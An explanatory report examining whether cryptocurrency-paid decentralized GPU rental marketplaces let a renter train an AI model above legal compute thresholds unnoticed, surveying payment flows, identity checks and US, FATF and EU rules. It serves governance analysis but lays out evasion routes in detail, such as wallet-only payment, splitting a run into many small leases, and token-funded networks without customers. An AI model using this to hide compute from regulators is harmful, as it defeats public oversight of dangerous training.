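# Decentralized GPU rental marketplaces paid in cryptocurrency as a gap in financial oversight

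## What these marketplaces are and why they raise a question for oversight

A GPU marketplace is an online service that matches people who want to rent graphics processors (GPUs) with many independent owners who have spare ones. The owner, or provider, may be a data centre with idle racks or one person with a few machines. The renter picks an offer, pays for the time used, and runs software on the provider's hardware. Some marketplaces take payment in cryptocurrency, and some collect little or no information about the renter's identity.

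Companies train large AI models on GPUs, and governments have begun to set rules for the largest training runs. Renting GPUs through a decentralized marketplace is not suspicious in itself, but a renter who could gather enough of them from strangers, pay in cryptocurrency and give no name might train a model above a legal threshold without the authorities knowing. Judging whether anyone could do this takes some knowledge of AI training, blockchains and how banks watch for crime.

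### GPUs and training

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but the chips also suit neural networks, whose work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A large language model is a collection of such numbers, called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters to compute an answer from input text without changing them.

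For a renter, running a trained model is very different from training one. A thousand users' questions can go to a thousand machines that never communicate. In training, all the GPUs work on one shared set of parameters, so they must keep exchanging huge volumes of data. In a data centre, that data travels over the interconnect, a set of links far faster than any internet connection. An outsider may still struggle to tell the two activities apart. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that both can use intensive computing power, and that some cloud companies deliberately build services whose contents they cannot inspect.

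The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion pieces of text, needs about 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU often used as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. A single H100 running at that speed without a pause would take 32 years, or about 280,000 H100-hours, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen would take two years. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so they need more GPU time than these figures suggest.

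### Blockchains, tokens and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, using common rules to agree on its contents, with no single company in charge. The computers can also run programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts. A smart contract might hold a renter's deposit and release it to the provider gradually as the work proceeds. A token is a cryptocurrency that a marketplace or network issues for payment or as a reward. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. People control their funds through a wallet, a set of cryptographic keys that others see only as an address without a name.

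Payment in cryptocurrency makes an investigator's work harder in some ways and easier in others. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe cryptocurrency payments as characteristically irreversible and note that anyone can open an account and move funds without registration or identification. They also note that blockchains do not, by themselves, keep anything confidential. On most of them, anyone can see the addresses, amount and time of a transfer, but not the names of the parties. A payment that a company records off-chain, in its own accounts, leaves no public trace.

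*Are you a DePIN?* (Andrew and Ballandies, 2025) explains a GPU rental service's token as a way to solve the cold-start problem. A network has nothing to sell until owners connect their hardware, and owners have little reason to connect it until there are customers. Tokens give owners a reason to join before then, because the tokens might rise in value.

### Four kinds of marketplace

The industry calls much of this DePIN, short for decentralized physical infrastructure network. In *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to wireless hotspots and storage drives as well as computing. The term is too broad to be much use for oversight, where it matters more who arranges the rental, who pays the provider, and who holds the records. The services fall into four kinds based on those differences.

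Akash is an open protocol that matches renters with providers on a blockchain. A renter posts a description of the hardware wanted and a maximum price, and providers have about five minutes to bid. Accepting a bid creates a lease, which is paid from a deposit every few seconds. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the request, order, bids and lease are all recorded on the blockchain, but the manifest, which contains the full instructions for what to run, goes directly to the provider. Providers also register on the blockchain, and Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* shows that they publish their capacity, region and GPU models there. An outsider can therefore see that one address rented certain hardware from another at a certain price, but not what the hardware did.

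io.net and Aethir are company-run aggregators with their own tokens. They pool other people's GPUs and sell access under their own names. Customers of io.net can pay in dollars or in a stablecoin, which the system converts into the network's token. Aethir invites owners to register their servers and earn its ATH token through service fees and rewards. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Aethir*, a review for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, found that prospective buyers had to fill out a form, so buying there is not fully automatic. Because a company runs each service, an authority can at least ask it for customer records.

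Some ordinary rental sites also accept cryptocurrency. On Vast.ai, renters buy credits in advance, either by card through the payment company Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com, according to the site's help page *Billing*. The cryptocurrency therefore passes through an outside payment business before it becomes credit.

**Reward-funded networks** pay hardware owners with newly issued tokens instead of customers' money. Templar does this for training, and Pearl does it for mining, the computation that secures some blockchains and distributes their new coins. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that Chutes, the leading sub-network of the Bittensor system, paid out 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earned from customers. In such a network, whoever sets the work may never pay the providers, so a search for a customer's payments could find nothing.

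These types overlap. Aethir's owners earn rewards as well as fees, and Andrew and Ballandies classify Akash as one of the networks that use tokens to attract hardware. A service can also change its payment methods from one month to the next, so an analyst should check each service before relying on its type.

### Why governments want to know about large training runs

The case for monitoring training runs starts from the fear that a sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Ideally a rule would apply to models with dangerous abilities, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They settle for computation as a proxy because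 it is relatively easy to define and measure. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call it a rough proxy. It also becomes less reliable over time, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model as algorithms and data improve.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares the three thresholds that matter most here, each ten times the previous one.

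| Size of training run | Where the threshold comes from | What applies above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues (a proposal) | Training prohibited |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (law) | Safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 (law) | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million |

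Neither law in the table forbids a large training run, so a developer who hid one from the EU or California would be evading the duties attached to it. The draft treaty would prohibit the run itself.

That draft is by far the strictest of the three, and no government has adopted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced it, acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The 10^24 ceiling is low by current standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

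Enforcement under the draft relies mostly on finding the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The definition of a cluster also includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. GPUs rented from fifty owners and joined over the internet for one training run would therefore count as a single covered cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the fifty small rentals were being used together.

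Kryś and colleagues use the term compute structuring for splitting a run among several cloud companies so that no single one sees anything large. The name comes from finance, where structuring means breaking a payment into amounts small enough to escape a reporting rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across many sites keeps improving, the largest runs could become less physically visible within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. This objection applies most strongly to monitoring the machines themselves, which is separate from monitoring the payments for them.

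### What financial oversight does, and why people propose it here

Banks and many other financial businesses must carry out identity checks on their customers (often called KYC, for "know your customer"), keep records, and monitor transactions. When something looks wrong, they file a suspicious-activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which collects these reports and passes leads to investigators. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) notes that what counts as suspicious often has no stable definition in advance. A payment that looks unremarkable alone can become suspicious once an analyst sees it among many others.

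Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using this kind of financial oversight to detect covert AI development. Financial institutions would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, monitor payments to known chip makers, and compare the results with customs data. As a precedent, they cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They also note that buyers could evade detection by using shell companies. Rahman is more confident and argues that private buyers in market economies cannot easily hide purchases on the scale that a large training run needs.

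Both arguments depend on somebody buying hardware, and a renter buys none. The renter pays no chip maker and has no hardware shipped across a border. The renter only makes a series of payments for computing time, perhaps to many providers and perhaps in cryptocurrency.

Egan and Heim's proposal comes closer to the rental case because it would have the companies that sell computing time run the identity checks. A provider already knows how much computing a customer has ordered, so it would not need to inspect the customer's code or data. That works well for a large cloud company with the whole order on its books. On a marketplace, each provider may see only its own lease, and where no company acts as an intermediary, it is not obvious who would add up a customer's leases.

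*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that transaction data alone cannot definitively identify a financial crime, and that investigators also need context from law enforcement. The difficulty is probably worse for AI training, because even in complete records, a payment for a forbidden run can look exactly like a payment for a permitted one. It is also unclear what past cases a monitoring system would learn from.

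Whether these marketplaces are a serious gap in oversight comes down to three tests.

- **Is there enough usable hardware?** Wu cautions that some networks' own capacity figures are so unreliable that regulators cannot easily tell real infrastructure from inflated claims.
- **Can it train one model together?** GPUs that belong to different owners in different buildings usually have only the internet between them, and a pile of rented chips is no use for a large run unless the training method can live with slow links.
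- **Would the payments show it?** That depends on which records exist, who holds them, and whether anyone could connect many small leases to one customer and then to a training run.

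## How a rental is paid for and where identity is checked

Renters can reach the Akash marketplace in two ways, and most of what an investigator could learn about a renter depends on which one that person used. On the Akash Console website, a customer signs in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account and pays by card. Console Air is separate software that connects to the renter's own cryptocurrency wallet. Renters can run their own copy of it, according to Akash Network's *Choosing Your Console*, so they need not go through a company's website. The wallet route leaves fewer records that name the renter.

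### A rental paid for from a wallet

The renter first gets AKT, Akash's token. Akash Network's *Deploy with Console Air* gives a minimum of one AKT and recommends five or more for testing, held in a wallet program such as Keplr. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reported a price of $0.61 for early November, which puts five AKT at about three dollars.

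If the renter buys AKT tokens from an exchange that a company runs, the exchange handles the money, keeps an account record and can ask for a name, as the law often requires. The renter could also swap another cryptocurrency for AKT on Osmosis, an exchange that runs as software on a blockchain, or receive AKT from somebody else. An investigator would then have to trace the payments back from address to address until they reach a business that has identified its customer. The identity check at such a business is probably the best chance of getting the renter's name, and it happens before the renter has any contact with Akash.

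Next, the renter turns AKT into ACT, a credit worth one dollar of computing time. The wallet sends AKT to a pool that the protocol controls, and the protocol credits the renter's account with ACT. No company handles the money, so none is in a position to ask for the renter's name. The blockchain records the address that paid, the account that received the credit, the amounts and the price.

The renter then posts a request, picks a bid and puts down a deposit in ACT. The lease is recorded on the blockchain with both parties' addresses. The deposit need not come from the renter, because a feature Akash added in 2025 lets several people fund one rental. Javed, in *2025 Year in Review*, a report for Akash, gives as examples grant programmes and company purchasing teams that pay for a developer's GPUs without controlling the work. The deposit may therefore come from a different address than the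 one on the lease for innocent reasons.

To start the machine, the renter contacts the provider's server directly. The renter's wallet signs a short-lived digital pass, and the server checks the signature against a public key from the blockchain to confirm that the renter holds the lease. This check proves control of the wallet but doesn't identify the person using it. The leaseholder can also issue passes to other people, limited to one lease, to reading the logs, or to a short period, so the person running the software may be neither the payer nor the leaseholder. A provider could in principle ask who the renter is, but bidding is quick and usually automated, so there is no obvious point at which to ask. Any connection logs stay with the provider.

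While the machine runs, the protocol draws on the deposit and credits the provider. If the deposit runs out, the lease ends. A long rental therefore needs either a large deposit or regular top-ups, and the blockchain records each one. Leases tend to be small. The average in 2025 was $25.03, according to Javed's figures, which is too small to attract attention on its own.

Finally, the provider converts the earnings to AKT and sells them for ordinary money. An exchange that handles the sale can ask for the provider's name, but it has no reason to know the renter's. Akash's setup tool for providers works on rented cloud machines as well as physical ones, so the provider might be reselling another company's computers. That company would then have a customer record for the provider but not for the renter.

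### How burning AKT and creating ACT changes the trail

Akash originally had a simpler payment system, in which renters paid providers in AKT. The price of AKT moved too much for open-ended leases, so Akash later also allowed stablecoins such as USDC. Renters spent $806,726 in USDC in 2025, about a quarter of that year's total of $3.15 million. The stablecoin option worked for customers but weakened demand for AKT, so Akash launched a system it calls burn-mint equilibrium on 23 March 2026.

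A renter who puts in *B* AKT when the price is *P* dollars receives *B × P* ACT, less a small spread. The protocol uses a 30-minute average price, which is harder to manipulate. When a bill for *A* ACT falls due, the protocol destroys that ACT and pays out *A* divided by the price of AKT at that moment, in AKT.

Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* gives an example in which a renter buys $1,000 of credit with 877 AKT, at $1.14 each. When the provider is paid, it receives 667 AKT if the price has risen to $1.50, or 1,111 AKT if it has fallen to $0.90. Both amounts are worth $1,000, and the protocol absorbs the difference by keeping some AKT out of circulation or creating more. The price swings are large for illustration. The document assumes that renters keep about seven days' credit on hand, so the difference would usually be much smaller.

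In Akash's design, the AKT goes into a vault, and the protocol pays providers from that vault before it creates new tokens, so the term "burning" is slightly misleading.

The vault makes payments harder for an investigator to trace. Software that traces cryptocurrency typically follows coins from one address to the next. On Akash it would now show every renter paying the vault and the vault paying every provider. The AKT that a provider receives could have come from any renter, or from no renter at all. Matching amounts would not help much, because 877 AKT went in and 667 came out.

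This settlement process closely resembles a mixer, a service that pools people's coins to hide where they came from, except that Akash records who paid whom. Under its design, each settlement produces a public entry with the lease number, the paying account, the provider, the ACT destroyed and the AKT paid out. Anyone who reads these entries can link the paying account to the provider without tracing coins. An analyst who relies on a general tracing tool could easily miss the link, because it appears in the marketplace's own records rather than in the flow of tokens.

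The entries still leave some gaps. The address that supplies AKT can differ from the account that receives the ACT, because the design allows an organisation's billing wallet, or Akash's own Console, to pay on a renter's behalf. An investigator therefore needs the records of both the ACT's creation and its spending. A renter can also turn unused ACT back into AKT and have the refund sent to a different address, so one account may be linked to three addresses, one that paid, one that rented and one that received the refund.

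Renters cannot transfer ACT to each other, so there should be no resale market in computing credit to complicate tracing payments. Every unit of ACT in an account started as AKT that somebody supplied for that account.

Akash's own documents differ on which token providers receive in the last step. In the design, the protocol pays providers in AKT as soon as it settles a bill. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, describes providers receiving ACT, which they can convert to AKT at the current price. Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview*, a guide for testers, describes the same process. Javed wrote the quarterly report after the launch, so it is probably the better source on the live system. If providers receive AKT immediately, one entry covers the whole payment. If they hold ACT and convert it when they like, the conversion is a separate event, perhaps weeks later, that combines the income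 from many renters. Looking up a few real settlements on the blockchain would resolve the question.

The protocol also has an emergency mode, which depends on the ratio of the value of the AKT in the vault to the amount of ACT outstanding. According to *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026), a ratio of 0.95 triggers a warning, and at 0.90 the protocol restricts the creation of new ACT but continues to settle existing bills. Renters can then pay directly in AKT until the ratio recovers. An analyst searching only for ACT would miss these payments.

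### Card payments

Akash accepts card payments, and customers who pay this way may never learn that a token is involved. When a customer pays $1,000 by card, the Console is designed to buy $1,000 worth of AKT on the market and convert it to ACT for that customer. On the blockchain, the payment comes from the Console's wallet.

Card customers are in the opposite position from wallet users. The public record of their payments points to Akash, while the Console's operator and the card companies hold their details. Murty's *Billing & Usage Analytics in Akash Console & API* describes account pages where card customers can see their credit purchases, download receipts and chart their usage. Wallet users have to look up their transfers on a block explorer, a website for searching a blockchain. With a legal request to the Console's operator, an authority could presumably get a card customer's email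 address, payments and leases together, which is far more than the blockchain shows. The design also includes an optional memo field that could hold a card receipt number. If the Console fills it in, a card payment can easily be matched to its on-chain counterpart.

A card is weaker evidence of a renter's identity than an identity check, because it leads to whoever the card issuer checked, who may not be the renter. Until September 2025, people could try Akash without signing up. Akash then began to require a card for its free trial, though it did not charge the card. Its stated reason was to filter out people who were not serious, rather than to identify customers.

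Most ordinary customers seem to come in this way. Akash Network's *Console Split*, which proposed separating the two entrances, argued that the wallet option served only "a small fraction of actual spend". Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air* gave 18 May 2026 as the date the wallet features would leave the main site. Stricter checks on the Console would therefore cover most of Akash's revenue but very few renters with something to hide, since they would use a wallet.

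### The move to Solana

Akash plans to leave its own blockchain for Solana, a much larger one that many projects share. The Block reported in October 2025 that Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, considered Solana a "strong contender", and Akash (2026) confirmed the choice on 2 November 2026. Holders of AKT had just approved the first stage of the move, with 97.3% in favour.

So far the change affects only the token, not the marketplace. The vote authorised a Solana version of AKT, exchangeable one for one, and a one-way portal that will stay open for two years. Daodu explains that moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal, which has no timetable. Akash first wants a trial of six weeks or more with at least 25 providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. The leases and the ACT system therefore remain on the old blockchain for now, and analysts should look for them there.

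During the transition, while AKT is on two blockchains, someone's purchase of AKT may appear on one and the marketplace's records on the other. The portal limits this problem somewhat if it carries tokens only towards Solana, as the plan implies, because a renter then cannot use it to bring AKT back from Solana and pay for a lease on the old chain. Once the marketplace moves too, analysts will need both archives to follow a long-standing customer, and any monitoring software written for the old chain will need replacing.

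### What each service asks renters and providers

Akash's protocol does not require a name. A renter needs a wallet with enough AKT, and a provider needs a wallet and a published description of the hardware. Only the companies that build websites on top of the protocol request personal details, and they can change their rules without altering it.

On the provider's side, Akash runs Homenode, a programme for people who want to rent out a gaming GPU at home. Homenode's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 18 February, require owners to supply a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address. Owners also declare that they are adults, that they are not on the US sanctions list, and that they are not citizens or residents of a sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea. The terms forbid false information but rely on owners to tell the truth. Payouts go straight to the owner's wallet.

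The table compares four services on the information that people hand over and on who could connect it to a name.

| Service and role | What the person provides | Who could supply a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Akash by wallet, renter (ACT since 23 March 2026) | Wallet address and signature | An exchange that sold the renter cryptocurrency |
| Akash Console, renter (card-only site planned from 18 May 2026) | Email, Google or GitHub login, and a payment card | The Console's operator and the card companies |
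| Akash protocol, provider | Wallet address, region and GPU models | An exchange where the provider sells AKT |
| Akash Homenode, provider (terms of 18 February 2026) | Name, email, wallet address and a sanctions declaration | Overclock Labs, the company behind Homenode |
| io.net, renter | Payment in dollars or a stablecoin | io.net, and the bank or card company if the renter pays in dollars |
| Aethir, renter | Details on a sales form | Aethir |
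| Aethir, provider | Registration of servers | Aethir |
| Vast.ai, renter | Payment by card or cryptocurrency | Vast.ai, and Stripe, BitPay or Crypto.com |

A company's payment method does not show whether it checks customers' identities. An official examining io.net, Aethir or Vast.ai would want to know the company's current terms and its actual practice, including which documents it requests, at what level of spending, and whether anyone verifies them. Aethir's form, for example, might start a thorough review of the buyer or only put the buyer in touch with a salesperson.

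io.net, Aethir and Vast.ai each have a company that can see a customer's whole account and count all the machines rented through it, even if it knows the customer only by an email address. On Akash's wallet route, no company has an account to examine. Someone would have to count the machines from the public record, where a renter with several wallets would appear as several renters.

A request for records could also easily go to the wrong organisation. Overclock Labs offers Homenode, while Akash Network's *Privacy Policy* names the Decentralized Cloud Foundation as the operator of the Akash Network website.

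### When new tokens pay the hardware owners

Unlike the rentals described so far, work on a reward-funded network may have no paying customer. On Bittensor, for example, participants called validators score the hardware owners' work, and the scores determine each owner's share of newly issued tokens. Existing token holders bear the cost, because each new token slightly dilutes the value of theirs. They receive no invoice and may not know what the hardware is doing.

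Suppose such a network trains a large model. The organisers choose the model and write the software, hundreds of owners contribute GPUs, and the protocol pays them all. No customer would have spent millions of dollars on computing, and the organisers might have spent money only on salaries and a few servers.

There would still be a financial trail, but it would lead to the people who supplied the hardware, who may have done nothing wrong, and only indirectly to whoever directed the training. The protocol's payments to these owners are generally public, and owners who want ordinary money have to sell their tokens somewhere. An investigator could start with those sales, identify some owners and ask them what software they ran, but only if somebody already suspected the network.

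Organisers also have trouble keeping a training run secret, because they have to attract GPU owners, which usually means telling strangers that the network exists and pays. That seems a poor choice for someone hiding from a government. I would not give this too much weight, though, because owners who know how they get paid may not need to know what the finished model is for.

Networks often mix the two kinds of payment. Even the Bittensor sub-network that Wu describes, which depends mainly on rewards, has some paying customers. Akash has also subsidised its providers, so their income has not always matched what renters spent. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* records that Akash returned 1.6 million AKT of unused provider incentives to its community treasury that quarter. When the price of AKT falls, some of the AKT that providers receive is newly created, although it still corresponds to a renter's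 payment.

To classify a network, an analyst has to compare the tokens it pays out with the revenue it takes in. The word "reward" is not reliable evidence, because Homenode's terms use it for money that comes from customers' fees.

### When the renter is a software agent

An AI agent can now carry out the whole rental. Javed's quarterly report describes AkashGuard, a February 2026 hackathon project that checks a group of online services every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose any failure. If the model's confidence is above 70%, the agent closes the broken deployment, opens a new one, accepts a provider's bid without human approval, and waits for the replacement to start.

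Agents can also hold money. Lightning Labs' *Announcing Wavelength* (2026) introduced a bitcoin wallet that an agent can operate through defined commands. The user keeps the keys, and a coordination service settles transfers between users without having sole control of the funds. Wavelength is unrelated to GPU rental, and an agent would have to exchange its bitcoin for AKT before using Akash's wallet route. But the tools exist for a program to hold funds, choose hardware, sign a lease and top up the deposit.

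Identity rules were written for people and companies, and an agent has no identity documents. What an investigator can learn depends on whether the agent rents through a customer's account or with its own wallet. Akash's Console lets card customers create API keys for their software. An agent with such a key acts under the customer's account, so an investigator can still trace it to a person through the email address and card. An agent with its own wallet has no account, so the best lead is whoever put money into the wallet. If the agent earned that money by selling a service, the lead may reach only its customers.

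Using an agent also makes it harder to establish who knew what. A person might tell an agent to get a job done cheaply and never see which providers it chose or how many leases it signed. Fifty small leases from fifty providers would look like deliberate splitting if a person had arranged them, but an agent might choose them because they were the fifty cheapest offers. An identity check on the agent's owner would give investigators someone to question, but they could no longer infer much about that person's intentions from the pattern of leases.

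It is unclear how common agent renters are. Akash expects them to become its main customers, and Javed, in an annual review, presents the 2025 figures as a sign that this has begun. Deployments (requests to run something) rose by 466% to 3.1 million, while the number active at year end fell by 69%. Javed takes this as evidence of a shift towards short jobs, such as those of agents that rent a machine for one task and then release it.

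The same figures give good reason for doubt. New leases rose by only 2.2%, to 126,025, so at most about 4% of the deployments resulted in hardware being rented. Agents might have posted requests and found no suitable bid, but tests or spam would produce the same numbers, and Akash had a spam attack in March 2025. The blockchain does not show whether a person or a program signed for a wallet, so counting the agents among Akash's renters would require evidence from outside the payment record.

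## Which financial and export rules apply

Financial rules and export rules could each require someone in a GPU rental to identify the renter. The financial rules apply to businesses that handle other people's money. The export rules apply to powerful chips and, since November 2026, to some of the ways foreign companies use them remotely. Neither set of rules includes a general duty to identify whoever rents a GPU, so an analyst has to check what each party (the renter, the provider, the company behind the website, and the exchange that sold the tokens) does with money and hardware.

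### Who counts as a money transmitter

The main US law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. A cryptocurrency business usually falls under it as a money transmitter. *General definitions*, in the online text of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a money transmitter as anyone who accepts money, or value that substitutes for it, from one person and transmits it to another person or place. A foreign company can qualify if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States.

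A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. For transfers of $3,000 or more, it must also verify the sender's identity, keep a record and pass the details to the next institution. Both thresholds are far above Akash's average lease of $25.03.

The rules are clearest for renters and providers. FinCEN's 2013 guidance on virtual currency treats someone who spends it on goods or services as a "user", who does not have to register. A provider accepts payment for its own service and does not transmit funds for others. In April 2014, FinCEN told a similar business, which rented out computers for mining cryptocurrency, that the rentals did not make it a money transmitter.

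A company such as io.net or Vast.ai is harder to classify. It takes money from a renter and passes some of it to an owner, which fits the definition of a money transmitter almost word for word. But the definition exempts a business that moves funds only as an integral part of selling some other good or service. FinCEN applies the exemption on three conditions: the good or service must be distinct from moving money, the business claiming the exemption must provide it, and moving the money must be necessary to provide it.

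In 2014 FinCEN accepted this argument from an escrow company, which held a buyer's payment until the seller had delivered, because holding and releasing the money was part of managing the sale. It rejected the same argument from a company that planned to take hotel guests' dollars and pay the hotels in bitcoin, because payment was its whole business. A GPU marketplace that finds the machine, meters the time and deals with faults looks more like the escrow company. FinCEN's rules probably don't require it to identify its renters, although FinCEN decides each case on its facts.

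Akash's Console is harder to classify because its conversion of card payments into AKT and then ACT looks much like the hotel plan. The operator could answer that its customers come for computing. That seems the better argument, but it is weaker if the protocol does all the matching and the operator sells little besides a convenient way to pay.

FinCEN's May 2019 guidance on cryptocurrency business models is the main text for the wallet route. FinCEN looks at who owns the funds, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether an intermediary has total independent control over them. A company that holds its customers' keys is therefore a money transmitter, while a supplier of wallet software whose users keep their own keys is not. The definition also excludes websites where traders post offers and then settle elsewhere among themselves. It does cover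 processors that accept cryptocurrency from a buyer and pay the merchant, so BitPay, which handles some of Vast.ai's payments, has duties that Vast.ai may not have.

FinCEN also said that when a program running on a blockchain transmits money for people, the definition can apply to the program, its owners or operators, or both. Akash's protocol moves value from renters to providers, but it is hard to say who would have to register. The people who run the blockchain's computers resemble suppliers of network access, whom the definition exempts. Holders of AKT can vote to change the software, but they never handle a renter's deposit. FinCEN's 2013 guidance also covers "administrators", businesses that issue a virtual currency and can redeem it. The protocol issues and redeems ACT, though by formula. A regulator who wanted to fill this gap would have to argue that a company or group controls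 the protocol in practice.

### Sanctions bind everyone, with or without identity checks

US sanctions apply to everyone under US jurisdiction, including a hobbyist renting out one gaming card. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of blocked people and organisations. Americans may not do business with them, or with companies in which blocked parties own half or more. Broad embargoes also cover places such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Civil liability is strict, so a provider who rents a server to a blocked company can owe a penalty even without knowing who the customer was.

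Strict liability gives providers a reason to check, but it does not legally require them to collect names. OFAC advises companies to screen customers according to their risk and considers the quality of that screening when it sets a penalty. In February 2021, for example, BitPay paid $507,375 to settle OFAC's case over 2,102 transactions, worth about $129,000 in total, by buyers in sanctioned places. BitPay had screened the merchants who were its direct customers but not the merchants' buyers, even though it held information, such as internet addresses, that showed where some of those buyers were.

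A provider on Akash's wallet route holds much less information about the renter. It could compare the renter's address with the cryptocurrency addresses on OFAC's list in seconds, but a new wallet will not be there. The United States also has no general embargo on China, so most Chinese AI companies are not blocked. Sanctions law would apply to a North Korean renter, if anybody recognised one, but it hardly restricts an ordinary company that trains a very large model.

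### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

If no company runs a marketplace, a government might try to sanction the software. In August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, and a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions in 2023. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

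The statute behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so the appeal depended on whether Tornado Cash's core contracts were property. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can stop other people from using it. Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to alter or remove the contracts in 2020, so they could not stop anyone, including North Korean hackers, from using them. The court concluded that the contracts had no owner and were not property. It also rejected the Treasury's fallback arguments that the software was a legal contract or a service, and left it to Congress to update the law.

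The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The following month the Texas court declared them unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Van Loon* covers only smart contracts that nobody can change, although people sometimes summarise the case as a ruling that the government cannot sanction software. Akash's token holders can change their protocol, so the *Van Loon* argument would probably not protect it as it stands, but the Treasury would still have to show whose property the protocol was. The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It does not protect a US provider who rents a machine to a blocked person, because the machine plainly has an owner.

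Developers face a separate risk of prosecution. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's creators, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Later that month Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said prosecutors would not approve new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and the accused has no custody or control of users' assets. A later administration could drop this prosecution policy without changing any law.

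### The international standard and the EU's version

Outside the United States, most countries start from the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF calls a regulated cryptocurrency business a virtual asset service provider. The definition covers anyone who, as a business and on behalf of others, exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency, transfers it, holds it for safekeeping, or provides financial services for the sale of a new token. It does not cover renters and providers who act for themselves.

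In guidance from October 2021, the FATF said that a program is not a service provider, but that the people who create, own or operate it may be if they keep control or "sufficient influence" over the arrangement, even if they call it decentralised. This goes further than FinCEN's focus on independent control of the funds. A country that followed the FATF's wording might well ask whether Overclock Labs, or whoever operates Akash's Console, has enough influence over Akash to count as a service provider.

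The FATF also has a "travel rule", which requires service providers to include the names of the sender and recipient when they transfer funds to one another. Countries may relax the checks for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. As of the FATF's June 2025 review, 99 jurisdictions had passed such a rule or were passing one. The rule covers little of the payment process for a GPU rental. When a renter moves tokens from an exchange to a private wallet, the exchange knows its customer, but no institution at the other end receives the names. The rule does not apply when the renter then pays for a lease from that wallet.

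The European Union has turned these standards into law. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires cryptocurrency service providers to obtain authorisation, and the last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Authorised firms must identify their customers under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules. Since December 2024, the EU has also applied the travel rule to transfers of any size between these firms. If a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet they claim to own, the firm must verify that they own it.

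A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation, already law in December 2026, will tighten these rules when it applies from 10 July 2027. Service providers will have to identify customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000, and they will not be allowed to offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide their users. Neither the current rules nor the new ones list companies that rent out computing among the businesses that must identify customers.

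MiCA's effect on the marketplaces themselves is less certain. The regulation excludes services that run in a fully decentralised way with no intermediary, which describes Akash's wallet route much better than its Console. A strict regulator might treat io.net's conversion of stablecoins into its own token as an exchange service. ACT may fall outside MiCA, which excludes digital assets that only the issuer accepts and that holders cannot transfer to one another. Renters cannot transfer ACT among themselves, but if providers receive it as payment, as some of Akash's documents describe, the issuer is not the only one accepting it, and it is doubtful that the exclusion applies.

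### Rules on the computing itself

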